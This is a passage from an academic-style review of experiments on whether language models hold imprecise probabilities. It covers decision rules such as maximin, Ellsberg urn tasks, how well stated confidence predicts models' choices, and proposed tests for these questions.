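In two of the error-cost versions, the formula gives the maximin agent a threshold below 0.1. A probability range 0.2 wide has a midpoint of at least 0.1, so the agent always acts in those versions.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the thresholds for each framing from the models' decisions. Weaker models showed clear gaps between framings, often needing a higher degree of belief to act when the prompt described the action as a bet. A maximin agent would do the same. But the researchers point out that risk aversion could also explain different behaviour in betting contexts. In the table, the thresholds under the two explanations are the same to two decimal places at $r=2$ and differ clearly only at longer odds.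 A model might also have learned to avoid gambling, especially on whether someone has kidney disease.

The strongest models largely lacked these gaps, which counts against maximin with wide ranges. The difference between the two maximin thresholds is $2hr/(r+1)$, or two-thirds of the range's width at $r=2$. If the thresholds differed by only 0.02 at that ratio, a maximin agent's range would be 0.03 wide. Reporting the lower probability instead of the midpoint would not change the difference, because both thresholds would move by the same amount.

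Predictive accuracy alone could not have shown this, because each prompt has its own $a_j$ and $b_j$, which lets the statistical model fit a separate threshold for each framing. The single-number account would therefore perfectly fit a maximin agent whose ranges all had the same width, however wide those ranges were.

The test with a second hidden number can detect ranges only if their width varies between cases and is not simply a function of the midpoint. Suppose two patients both have a midpoint of 0.38, but the first has a range of 0.36 to 0.40 and the second a range of 0.28 to 0.48. At $r=2$, a maximin agent would accept the bet on the first patient, because the midpoint is above its threshold of 0.35, but not on the second, where the threshold is 0.43. A second number could capture this difference. But the kidney disease profiles follow a standard list of facts such as age, weight and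 smoking, so the amount of evidence may hardly vary between patients. It probably varies more between Werewolf transcripts, since players learn more as a game goes on. Running the same analysis on simulated maximin agents would show how much variation in width the test can detect.

Two other decision rules for imprecise agents, E-admissibility and maximality, predict no framing gap. Compared with the bet, the error-cost version lowers the value of both options by $r$ points if the patient has the disease and leaves them unchanged otherwise. The difference in expected value between the options is therefore the same in both framings, whatever the probability of disease. In either framing, both rules permit either choice whenever the agent's range of probabilities includes $1/(r+1)$.

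If an agent following one of these rules picked a random probability from its range each time, the fit could still be very good. Suppose the midpoints of its ranges have a standard deviation of 0.2 across patients. If each range is 0.2 wide, the midpoints would explain 92 per cent of the variance in the agent's stated probabilities. If each range is 0.4 wide, they would still explain 75 per cent. The reported 60 to 90 per cent, which combines several kinds of answer, is not high enough to rule out such an agent.

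The strongest models switched sharply from never acting to always acting, which is better evidence against imprecise credences. With ranges 0.2 wide, that switch would be spread over a fifth of the probability scale. An agent that always declined when undecided would also switch sharply, but its thresholds would be too high in every framing, whereas the strongest models' thresholds were close to the instructed ones. The experiment cannot rule out an agent that always uses the midpoint of its range, because that agent would switch sharply at the correct thresholds.

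The prompts also gave the models no way to abstain. A model could decline a bet, but one with a precise credence would also decline if the probability was too low. The verbal scale included "neither likely nor unlikely", but the statistical model treats this as the middle of the scale, not as a refusal to judge. Smolin and Wilder also dropped every case where any of the 16 answers did not follow the required format. They kept at least 99 per cent of cases for the two GPT-5.6 models but lost 37 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. If any of the missing answers expressed indecision, the analysis left them out.

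A version of the experiment designed to find ranges would include bets against the event. At $r=2$, a maximin agent with $h=0.1$ would accept a bet on the disease if its midpoint was at least 0.43 and a bet against it if its midpoint was at most 0.57. For a risk-neutral agent with a precise credence, those thresholds would be 0.33 and 0.67. The experiment would also pair cases that get the same stated probability but differ in how much evidence supports it, which would make any effect of the range's width easier to detect.

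### Separating beliefs from preferences

Smolin and Wilder could compare thresholds with the instructed values because the stated probabilities set the scale for their hidden number. Choices alone are much weaker evidence of belief because they also depend on how the agent values the payoffs. Suppose an agent is indifferent between 40 points for certain and a ticket that pays 100 if X is true and nothing otherwise. If it values points in proportion to their number, its credence in X is 0.4. If it is risk-averse and values 40 points 60 per cent as much as 100, its credence is 0.6.

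Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, studied how serious this problem is with realistic amounts of data. In Helzner's model, the probability of choosing option $i$ is

$$\frac{e^{\alpha V_i}}{\sum_k e^{\alpha V_k}},$$

where $V_i$ is the option's expected utility. If the sensitivity $\alpha$ is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows, it chooses the best option more and more reliably. On simulated choices, the method recovered $\alpha$ well but could barely separate the agent's beliefs from its utilities. The choices depend on both only through expected utility, so a change in one can largely compensate for a change in the other.

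In principle, choices with known odds make it possible to identify the agent's utilities, because its beliefs about the odds no longer matter. But in Helzner's simulations, replacing some of the uncertain choices with known-odds ones, while keeping the total number the same, narrowed the intervals for the utilities by less than 1 per cent. Gambles chosen specifically to reveal utilities might narrow them more.

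Allowing for credal sets would make the problem harder, since an agent's caution could then come from its utilities or from the width of its range of probabilities. Helzner's method does not cover credal sets. It requires each option to have a single value, so it cannot accommodate Levi's theory, on which two acceptable options may be incomparable rather than equally good. Maximin does give each option a single value, but the slope of that value changes abruptly where the worst-case probability changes, so the usual fitting software would need adjusting.

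The method could mislead researchers if they applied it to an agent with incomparable options. An agent that chose at random between options it could not compare would appear to have a low $\alpha$, as if it were careless about expected utility. The fitted curve would also rise smoothly as a bonus grew, hiding the plateau that the sweetening test is designed to detect.

The measured sensitivity may also depend on the sampling temperature, which a user can change without giving the model any new evidence about the options. In a small demonstration with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Helzner detected an effect of temperature on $\alpha$ in two of the four combinations of model and task.

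### Do models act on the confidence they state?

Tests that combine stated probabilities with choices assume that the two are connected, but the evidence for this is mixed. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models for probabilities on questions from Metaculus, then showed them the market's probabilities and had them bet. At best, a model bet on the side its stated beliefs favoured 79 per cent of the time. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often bet against their stated beliefs more than half the time. Yet nearly all the models chose the right side when betting on a fair coin, so most of them understood the task.

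A model that trusted the market might move its estimate towards the market's, which would make its bets smaller but would not normally change which side looked better. The models were not picking sides at random, since they usually chose the same side whether the prompt told them to value money in proportion to its amount or on a logarithmic scale, with a correlation of around 90 per cent. This counts against explaining the mismatches by a wide credal set, even though E-admissibility allows bets on either side when the market's probability falls within the range. A maximin agent with such a credal set would not bet at all, and with the logarithmic scale, most models would have come closer to what their stated beliefs recommended by not betting.

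Pal and colleagues found somewhat better agreement in two other experiments. When models were less confident of an answer, they were generally more likely to use a search tool and to give up the answer if a user challenged it. These relationships were only moderate, and the link between confidence and tool use was sometimes close to zero. Across all the experiments, calibration and consistency were only weakly correlated, with an average correlation of 0.17.

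Models may also fail to adjust their choices to the stakes. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or abstain on test questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost $\lambda$ points, and abstaining earned nothing. A model that maximises its expected score should answer only if its confidence is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.91 when $\lambda$ is 10 and 0.99 when it is 100. The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties, and their stated confidence hardly changed.

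On a very difficult set of questions called HLE, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 0.67. At penalties of 10 or more, its choice to answer or abstain was the best one for its stated confidence only 26 per cent of the time. Its average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, was −0.54, but would have been −0.09 if a program had made the best choice for the model's stated confidence. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

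A learned habit of always answering explains a model's failure to abstain better than imprecision does. A maximin agent would compare the required confidence with the lower end of its probability range, so it would abstain more often than an agent whose single probability is the midpoint of that range.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered GPT, Claude and Llama models a series of programming contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. The models were overconfident, but whether the stated chance exceeded a threshold correctly predicted nearly all their decisions. Barkan and colleagues concluded that the decisions were approximately rational, given the stated chances.

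Two features of the study make this agreement less impressive. The model gave its estimate just before its decision in the same reply, so it could choose a decision that matched the estimate. The researchers also fitted a separate threshold for each level of past profit, using the same decisions they then used to measure accuracy.

All the models needed an estimated chance of success above 50 per cent before they would accept, which Barkan and colleagues interpreted as risk aversion. That interpretation assumes that each estimate was an exact credence. A maximin agent that reported the midpoint of a range 20 percentage points wide would also wait until its estimate reached 60 per cent, so the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

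In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and stated their confidence without knowing that they would later have to make a choice. Each model then saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt. Probabilities based on the answer's tokens showed no such difference on average.

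This does not by itself show that stated confidence measures something other than the chance of being right. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below a fixed level, its decisions will closely match its confidence, even if that confidence poorly predicts whether its answers are correct. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the token probabilities could explain, using four models that answered without reasoning first.

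The remainder still predicted whether the model would abstain (median AUROC 0.64), so it was not only noise. It did not predict whether the answer was correct (median AUROC 0.49).

Kumaran found a similar pattern inside Gemma 4. Just after the model had answered, and before any mention of abstaining, a probe of its activations predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only about 0.66. Changing the activations along a direction linked specifically to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained. Kumaran interprets stated confidence as mainly reflecting how ready the model is to stand by its answer.

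These studies test different abilities, so their results conflict less than they first seem to. A model can reliably abstain on the answers it is least confident about without abstaining more when mistakes have worse consequences. Kumaran and Barkan and colleagues kept the stakes fixed and found a close link between confidence and decisions. Wang and colleagues changed the stakes and found almost no change in the models' decisions. Smolin and Wilder also changed the stakes, and their strongest models did adjust their decisions. But those decisions were about patients, players and experiments, so a habit of always answering questions would not have interfered.

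Kumaran's results also suggest that stated probabilities and choices could fit well because both come from a general readiness to commit. A single number could then predict a model's choices without being its credence in anything. This is less of a worry for the kidney disease cases, where the model judges a patient instead of its own answer. Researchers could check by asking the model, for example, whether to bet that a patient has the disease and whether to bet that the patient does not have it. A higher credence that the patient has the disease would make the model more willing to accept the first bet and less willing to accept the second, whereas a general readiness to commit would make it more willing to accept both.

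## Choices between known and unknown odds

The best-known experiment on unknown odds, which the economist Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961, also uses bets on both sides of an event. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Before someone draws one ball, you choose between bets A and B, then between C and D.

| Bet | Pays $100 if the ball is | Chance of winning |
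|---|---|---|
| A | red | 1/3 |
| B | black | 0 to 2/3 |
| C | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| D | black or yellow | 2/3 |

C is a bet against black, and D is a bet against red. Most people choose A over B and D over C, and *Decision structure of risky choice* (2017) reports that researchers have replicated this result many times. Economists call uncertainty about the odds themselves "ambiguity", and they call a preference for known odds "ambiguity aversion".

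### Why no single probability fits

Let $b$ be your credence that the ball is black, so that your credence in yellow is $2/3-b$. If you strictly prefer A to B, then

$$\frac13>b.$$

If you strictly prefer D to C, then

$$\frac23>\frac13+\left(\frac23-b\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad b>\frac13.$$

No value of $b$ satisfies both conditions. Risk aversion doesn't explain the choices either. Every bet pays $100 or nothing, so the better bet is the one more likely to win.

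The choices also break what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. A and B both pay nothing for a yellow ball. If we change that payoff to $100, A becomes C and B becomes D. Since yellow pays the same under both bets in each pair, the change should not affect your preference, and anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

Maximin produces the usual choices. If the credal set includes every possible mix of black and yellow, the lowest chances of winning are 1/3 for A, 0 for B, 1/3 for C and 2/3 for D. E-admissibility permits the usual choices but doesn't require them. An agent that followed it and chose at random between permitted options would pick B and C as often as A and D.

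*From Insurance to Urns* (Helzner 2026) describes three interpretations of how people choose between known and unknown odds. Behavioural economists commonly treat the pattern as a bias. Ellsberg defended it as a reasonable response to poorly specified probabilities. Levi argued that the chooser may have no complete ranking of the bets.

The algebra depends on strict preferences. Someone with a credence of exactly 1/3 in each colour values the two options in each pair equally, and might always choose A and D because known odds are easier to think about. To rule this out, an experimenter has to make the known odds slightly worse and see whether the person still chooses A and D.

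### Matching probabilities

Making the known odds gradually worse also measures how strong the preference is. Suppose you can choose between a bet that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays $100 if you draw a winning ball from an urn of 100. You choose the bet on rain when the urn has few winning balls, but switch to the urn once it has enough. If you switch at 40, your matching probability for rain is 0.40. *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures* (2024) describes how economists use matching probabilities to analyse decisions under ambiguity. Because the two bets have the same prize, your attitude to money doesn't affect the choice, as in Ellsberg's problem.

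The researcher then finds the matching probability for no rain. For an agent with a single credence that maximises expected value, the two matching probabilities add up to 1. A maximin agent's matching probabilities are its lower probabilities for rain and no rain, so their sum falls short of 1 by the width of its range.

The table shows the results for four choosers.

| Chooser | Match for rain | Match for no rain | Shortfall |
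|---|---|---|---|
| Exact credence of 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Maximin, range of 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Gives the worst case three-quarters of the weight and the best case one-quarter, range of 0.2 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Exact credence of 0.6, but marks down every bet on the weather by 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The second and third choosers have identical matching probabilities, although one range is twice as wide as the other. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) note the same problem in a model of investment choices, where a very cautious person with a narrow range behaves exactly like a less cautious person with a wide one. A shortfall therefore measures the width of a range only if we know how cautious the chooser is. The fourth chooser has no range and just dislikes betting on the weather.

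No published study appears to have measured matching probabilities in language models. Researchers could measure them by varying the number of winning balls across separate conversations and finding where a model's choices switch. Asking the model how many winning balls would make the two bets equally good would be easier but less reliable, because its answer might not match its choices. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports an experiment with 25,920 calls to four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in which the models tended to choose the gamble with the better chance of winning but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize.

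### What models choose

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. In a typical prompt, one urn had 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other had 50 red and black balls in an unspecified ratio. Drawing red from the chosen urn paid $30. The researchers varied the prize and the order of the options, and recorded how often each model chose the known urn.

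Most of the models chose the urn with known odds nearly every time. People are much less consistent. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) cites a survey of 39 Ellsberg-type experiments in which, on average, slightly more than half of the participants were classified as ambiguity-averse. The non-reasoning version of Olmo 3 mostly followed the order of the options, which at first made it seem indifferent between the urns.

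A general dislike of risk does not seem to explain the results, because the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model closely followed expected value when the odds were known. But the urn task, in which only red paid out, cannot distinguish a credal set from a single probability. A model that believed the unknown urn had fewer red balls than black would choose the known urn. A model that gave red a probability of exactly 0.5 might also choose it, if it broke the tie in favour of the familiar option.

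Tak and colleagues also tried to make the models act as if they were sad. Sadness tends to make people less ambiguity-averse. When the researchers added a vector associated with sadness to the models' internal activations, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the reasoning version of Olmo 3 chose the known urn less often, even though the prompt contained the same evidence about the urns. This suggests that a credal set based on that evidence doesn't fully explain the choices, though the vector might also have altered the models' beliefs or disrupted their reasoning.

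In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) had models choose between an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and an urn with 100 balls in an unknown mix. The models chose an urn for a $20 bet on red, then an urn for a $20 bet on black. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each answered 100 times, and all 400 answers favoured the known urn for both colours. A chooser that broke ties at random would pick the known urn for both bets a quarter of the time.

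A fixed way of breaking ties could still produce the result. So could a tendency to pick the first option, because the prompt always listed the known urn first. Each model's 100 answers were repeats of a single prompt at a temperature of 0.5, so they are weak evidence of how the model would respond to other wordings.

The ambiguity question was one of six about preferences that Bini and colleagues gave to 12 models. Across all six, the large, newer models were about 27 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to give the answer most people give. On questions about beliefs, such as those testing for the gambler's fallacy, the newer models were more likely to answer correctly. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have made the models' preferences more human-like. If so, models may choose the known urn because the people who rated their answers prefer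 it.

Helzner's demonstration with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet included choices among 30 urn gambles with prizes of up to $3. Eight gambles specified the number of balls of every colour. Twelve gave only limits for some colours, such as at least 15 black and at least 15 yellow among 60 balls. The other ten gave the number for one colour and left the rest as an unknown mixture, as in Ellsberg's gambles. Each model made 300 choices at each of five temperatures. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026), Helzner's report on GPT-4o, estimated that the model's sensitivity to expected utility fell from about 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at 1.5.

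Helzner says that this does not test ambiguity aversion. The analysis leaves out credal sets and pools all three levels of ambiguity. If a model avoided the unknown mixtures, that would affect the overall sensitivity estimate, but the estimate could not show that avoidance was the cause. Analysing each level separately is a priority for future work.

No published study appears to have given Ellsberg's problem to the frontier models of 2026. The closest is *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which tested 20 frontier and open models on gambles. Some prompts stated the odds, while others showed past outcomes from which the model had to infer them. Reasoning models tended towards rational choices and behaved similarly with both kinds of prompt, whereas conversational models behaved very differently between the two. A maximin agent should be more cautious when it has to infer the odds from a few outcomes,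 so the reasoning models' behaviour is some evidence against maximin with wide ranges of probabilities. It is weaker evidence if the histories were long enough to make the odds fairly clear.

### A famous problem with the ignorance written in

Urn tasks are among the most widely used methods for studying ambiguity aversion, according to *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026). Models have therefore probably seen many descriptions of Ellsberg's problem, along with the usual choices and the arguments for and against them. A model that picks the urn with known odds may be repeating what people do in that experiment. Changing the colours or the number of balls would not disguise the problem much.

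The prompt also specifies exactly what is unknown. In the three-colour urn, the number of black balls must be between 0 and 60, so the range of possible probabilities follows from arithmetic. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) makes this point about human choosers, who know that any sensible belief about the urn belongs to a simple family of probabilities. As with the ten-ball urn described earlier, a model can work out the range without holding an imprecise credence.

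In a 1985 passage quoted in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), Einhorn and Hogarth objected that examples with urns and coins hide how rarely we know exactly what process generates an outcome. A model choosing between a bet on an urn and a bet on next year's harvest in a little-known district gets no list of possible probabilities for the harvest, so it has to rely on what relevant information it has and how much it lacks.

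### Ambiguity aversion without a credal set

Even a genuine preference for known odds does not require a credal set. Suppose someone thinks an unknown urn is equally likely to contain all red balls or all black balls. This is a single, exact distribution over the possible urns, and it gives red an average probability of 0.5. Suppose they also value a chance $p$ of winning at $\sqrt p$. A bet on either colour is then worth $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, with the known urn, but only $(1+0)/2=0.5$ with the unknown one. They prefer the known urn for both colours because they dislike uncertainty about the chance of winning, although their beliefs are precise. Their matching probability for each colour would be 0.25, so the two would sum to 0.5, which is 0.5 short of 1.

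Kuzmics and colleagues found that people's choices can also conflict with the standard theories of ambiguity aversion, including maximin. In their experiment, one urn held 49 white and 51 red balls, and the other held 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown mix. Participants could bet $10 on white from the known urn, or on green or yellow from the unknown one. They had to decide in advance how they would bet after seeing each of the four possible results of two draws from the unknown urn, with the first ball put back before the second draw.

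The most common plan, chosen by 13 of the 27 participants, was to bet on green after two greens, on yellow after two yellows, and on white after one of each. This looks like sensible caution, but another plan is better whatever the urn contains. After green then yellow, bet on green, and after yellow then green, bet on yellow. The two orders are equally likely, so the order works like a fair coin. If the share of green balls is $g$, the chance of winning after a mixed result is

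$$\frac{g+(1-g)}{2}=\frac12,$$

which beats the 0.49 chance of drawing white. A maximin agent that knew nothing about the urn would therefore never bet on white after both mixed results.

Of the 27 participants, 18 chose plans that were worse than an available alternative in this way. Of the 17 who bet on white after both mixed results, 15 said they would also have bet on white if there had been no draws to see. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that the same motive probably explains both choices, so the standard theories may wrongly explain Ellsberg's original result too. But the sample was small, and the better plan is easy to miss because it raises the overall chance of winning by only $0.02g(1-g)$, at most half a percentage point, or five cents on a $10 bet.

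This experiment would be useful for testing models because the familiar answer differs from the one maximin requires. A capable model that follows maximin should find the better plan. If a model instead bets on white after both mixed results, it may have learned a simple preference for known odds.

Dembo and colleagues studied a larger set of human choices. In each of 50 rounds, 154 people divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid out in a different state of the world. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two had unknown probabilities that added up to 2/3. The researchers compared these people with 168 others who did the same task knowing that the three states each had a probability of 1/3.

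Each person's score is the share of the budgets that would remain if the budgets were cut just enough to make the choices fit a theory, so a score of 1 is a perfect fit. Choices fitted expected utility about as well with unknown odds as with known ones. But when the odds were unknown, only 28.6 per cent of people scored above 0.9 for expected utility with equal probabilities, compared with 68.2 per cent for a broad class of theories that allow several probability distributions.

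The broader class can fit more choices partly because it is less restrictive. Dembo and colleagues compared a specific theory of ambiguity aversion, which includes maximin, with a theory that gives every state the same probability but does not require people to maximise expected utility. The ambiguity theory fitted 42.9 per cent of people better, and the single-probability theory fitted 44.8 per cent of people better. People therefore don't provide a uniform standard for comparing models. Many choices violated expected utility even in the group with known odds, where ambiguity played no part, so an experiment on models also needs a comparison with known odds.

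### Betting on what a model does not know

A better experiment would use events about which the model has different amounts of information, such as rainfall next June in London and in a small town that few texts describe. For each place, the researcher would first find an amount of rain that the model gives about an even chance of being exceeded. Bets on rainfall exceeding those amounts would then resemble bets on the two coins, because the model has a lot of information about London's climate and little about the town's.

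The researcher would have the model choose between a bet that the rainfall will be above that amount and a draw from an urn, changing the number of winning balls to find the matching probability. Separate conversations would be used to find the matching probability for rainfall below that amount. If the model has a single credence about each place and maximises expected value, there should be no shortfall for either place. If it has a wider credal set for the town and follows maximin, the shortfall should be greater there. A general dislike of bets on the weather would produce about the same shortfall for both places.

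An evaluation should offer bets on opposite sides of an event in separate conversations, because together they can cancel out the ambiguity. If a coin toss decides which bet counts, a model that takes both bets has an even chance of winning, whatever the event's probability. Dembo and colleagues cite an Ellsberg experiment with people in which paying for one randomly selected choice roughly halved the measured ambiguity aversion.

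A model might still avoid the town because unfamiliar names appear near cautious language in its training text. To check this, researchers could use two models and two towns, with each model familiar with a different town, and confirm with factual questions which town each model knows. Both models would see the same prompts, so if each showed a greater shortfall for the town it knew less about, the wording of the bets could not explain the difference.

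The researchers could also disguise Ellsberg's problem as a choice between batches of seeds or deliveries, and include a version with known odds. The prompts should all have the same tone, because a threatening description of the unknown option might change a model's choices without changing its beliefs. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) found that positive but irrelevant images made models choose a risky investment 16.8 percentage points more often, but hardly changed their stated probabilities.

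Asking models for probabilities separately from decisions would help detect such effects. Sun, Min and colleagues did this with six models in navigation, medical triage and investment tasks (*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, 2026). For most of the models, the relationship between beliefs about risk and decisions was stable within each task. If the models in the rainfall experiment were equally consistent, researchers could more easily tell whether a change in their bets came from a change in belief.

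A greater shortfall for the less familiar town would also fit a precise distribution over chances combined with a dislike of uncertainty about them. Letting the model divide a budget could help distinguish this from maximin. Suppose one asset pays $1 if June is wetter than the chosen amount, another pays $1 if it is not, and their prices add up to $1. A maximin agent with a range of 0.4 to 0.6 for a wet June should buy equal amounts of both whenever the first costs between 40 and 60 cents, which guarantees the same payoff either way. A risk-averse agent with a precise distribution would change its purchases gradually with the price and buy equal amounts at only one price. The researcher would also have to repeat the task with a fair coin, because a model that had learned to diversify might buy equal amounts over a range of prices there too.

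## What models do when no option dominates

If a model's stated probability ranges affect its choices, a wide range should sometimes lead to a different choice from a narrow one. Suppose a model gives one event a probability of 0.3 to 0.7 and another a probability of 0.48 to 0.52. Both midpoints are 0.5, so an agent that used only the midpoint would treat bets on the two events alike. No published study appears to have compared models' choices under wide and narrow ranges with the same midpoint. The nearest studies compare models' answers with their ranges, give models choices that the available information doesn't settle, or let them pay for help.

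### Chosen answers and the maximin rule

Yang and colleagues had models answer questions from AmbigQA and compared each answer with the ones that four rules would pick. Maximin picks the answer with the highest lower probability, and maximax picks the one with the highest upper probability. A third rule picks the answer with the highest single probability. The fourth, an averaged Bayesian rule, averages each answer's probability over several generated clarifications of the question and picks the answer with the highest average. The models' answers matched maximin most often.

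This result would mean more if the rules often disagreed, but Yang and colleagues do not report how often they did. With only two candidate answers and coherent ranges, maximin and maximax cannot disagree. The lower probability of B is then one minus the upper probability of A, and the upper probability of B is one minus the lower probability of A, so

$$\underline{P}(A)>\underline{P}(B)\iff\underline{P}(A)+\overline{P}(A)>1\iff\overline{P}(A)>\overline{P}(B).$$

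The midpoint of A's range is also above 0.5 in exactly these cases. The rules can lead to different choices only when there are more candidates, as in this example.

| Answer | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.25 |

Maximin picks A, while maximax and the midpoint both pick B. A model that kept choosing A in such cases would be giving special weight to the lower end of its ranges. When one answer has the highest lower probability, midpoint and upper probability, all three rules pick it, so choosing it doesn't show which of the three matters to the model.

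The comparison did not include a rule that uses the midpoint of each range. The single probabilities came from other prompts, so maximin may have outperformed them because asking for ranges makes a model consider the candidates more carefully. Maximax is a fairer alternative to compare with maximin because it used the same ranges, but few people would expect a model to choose its answers by their best case.

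A model's choice of answer may also affect the probability ranges it reports. Yang and colleagues describe the task as picking an answer and then reflecting on the choice. A model may give an answer a high lower probability because it has already settled on that answer, much as Kumaran found that stated confidence tracks readiness to stand by an answer. The lower probability would then match the choice without having guided it.

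Even if a model's choices matched maximin perfectly, this would not show that the model treats some answers as incomparable, because maximin ranks every answer by one number. A model with a single score for each answer would match maximin perfectly if it reported that score as its "smallest plausible" probability and added some amount to get the upper probability.

### Preferences that the prompt leaves open

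In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested whether four models recognise that a comparison has no settled answer. They gave the models someone's ranking of individual items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. Suppose the ranking, from best to worst, is apple, banana, cherry, date. The person should prefer apple and cherry to banana and date, because apple ranks above banana and cherry ranks above date. But the ranking does not settle whether they would prefer apple and date to banana and cherry, because that depends on how much better the apple is than the other fruit.

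GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B each faced three kinds of ranking, which makes 12 combinations. When the ranking settled the comparison, the models were right every time in 11 combinations and 85 per cent of the time in the other. When it did not, they answered "can't decide" at most 20 per cent of the time, and never in seven of the combinations. They nearly always chose the bundle with the person's favourite item, and all four did so even when that item was alone and the other bundle had more than 20 items.

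A model could reasonably choose a bundle if it said what it was assuming. When Hosseini and colleagues also accepted such answers, no model scored above 23 per cent. Claude and GPT-OSS-120B never abstained on 60 comparisons where no bundle dominated, whether the temperature was 0 or 1, so random sampling does not explain the result. Letting the models write code did not help, because they wrote the assumption into the program.

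The models did better with other sources of indeterminacy. GPT-5.2 always noticed when a question concerned an item missing from the list, at least when the prompt added "if known". In another task, the models had to say whether a set of pairwise comparisons implied that one item was better than another. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B usually recognised pairs that the comparisons left open, but they sometimes missed a chain of comparisons that settled a pair. Claude almost never recognised the open pairs until the researchers offered "not enough information to decide" as one of several choices. It then did so nearly every time, but its accuracy on one set of settled pairs fell from 100 to 33 per cent. An option to abstain can therefore lead a model to abstain without reason, so a test for imprecise credences also needs choices that any reasonable belief would settle.

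In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied the further complication that missing information may not matter. Suppose you are choosing an apartment for a group and don't know how one member ranks two of the candidates. If the same apartment is best either way, you can choose it without asking. If each ranking favours a different apartment, you should ask. If no apartment meets the budget, asking about preferences won't help, and you should propose relaxing a requirement.

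GPT-6 Astra made the right decision on 92.6 per cent of 4,320 such tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 came on the half of the tasks where it should have acted, so it failed on about 14 per cent of those and less than 1 per cent of the rest. Claude 5 Sonnet also made most of its errors by failing to act. On a separate set of matched pairs of tasks, GPT-6 Astra got both decisions right 76.7 per cent of the time under the original instructions and 98.3 per cent when Li and colleagues spelled out what each kind of reply should contain.

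An agent with a credal set has reason to hesitate between two options only if different probabilities in the set favour different options. If its probabilities for X range from 0.3 to 0.7, it has no reason to hesitate between a certain 20 and a ticket that pays 100 if X is true, because the ticket's expected value is at least 30. A model that hesitates even when every probability favours the same option is probably reacting to the uncertainty in the question, whether or not that uncertainty affects the decision.

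Both studies concern preferences described in the prompt. A model with precise credences about everything can still fail to identify that someone else's ranking is incomplete, or can identify it perfectly by logic alone. The results do show that a model's failure to answer "can't decide" is only weak evidence that it has a definite view, because these models gave definite answers even when the described preferences didn't imply one.

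### Indecision in models' own choices

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked models for their own judgement on which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients could differ in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. One version also offered the option of flipping a coin, which people chose fairly often across the questions but models rarely did. Replacing the coin with statements such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

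The coin was free, so E-admissibility would permit an undecided agent to use it but would not require it to. The indecision would also be about values, since the prompt states the relevant facts about both patients. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) shows that sets of probabilities, sets of utilities or both can represent an agent that cannot rank its options. People's indecision often comes from their values, and *Optimal Consumption–Investment Problems under Time-Varying Incomplete Preferences* (2023) cites five experiments as evidence of incomplete preferences that do not come from a lack of information. A test for imprecise credences should therefore offer the same prize for both options, so that only the probabilities can make the choice hard.

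Dickerson and colleagues also trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by people who had the coin option. Before training, none of the models ever chose the coin. Afterwards they often did, but over 60 per cent of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped. They had learned to express indecision, but mostly not in the cases where people did. A model that learns from people how to talk about probabilities could likewise give wide ranges about as often as people do, but for the wrong events.

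If a model has no way to abstain, its indecision might show up in repeated choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, made seven open models choose repeatedly between every pair of items in each of four lists. Two of the lists had factual answers, one comparing the populations of American cities and the other the half-lives of isotopes. If a model has one ranking and reports it with independent noise, and it picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The models broke this rule too often for a single noisy ranking to explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed fixed.

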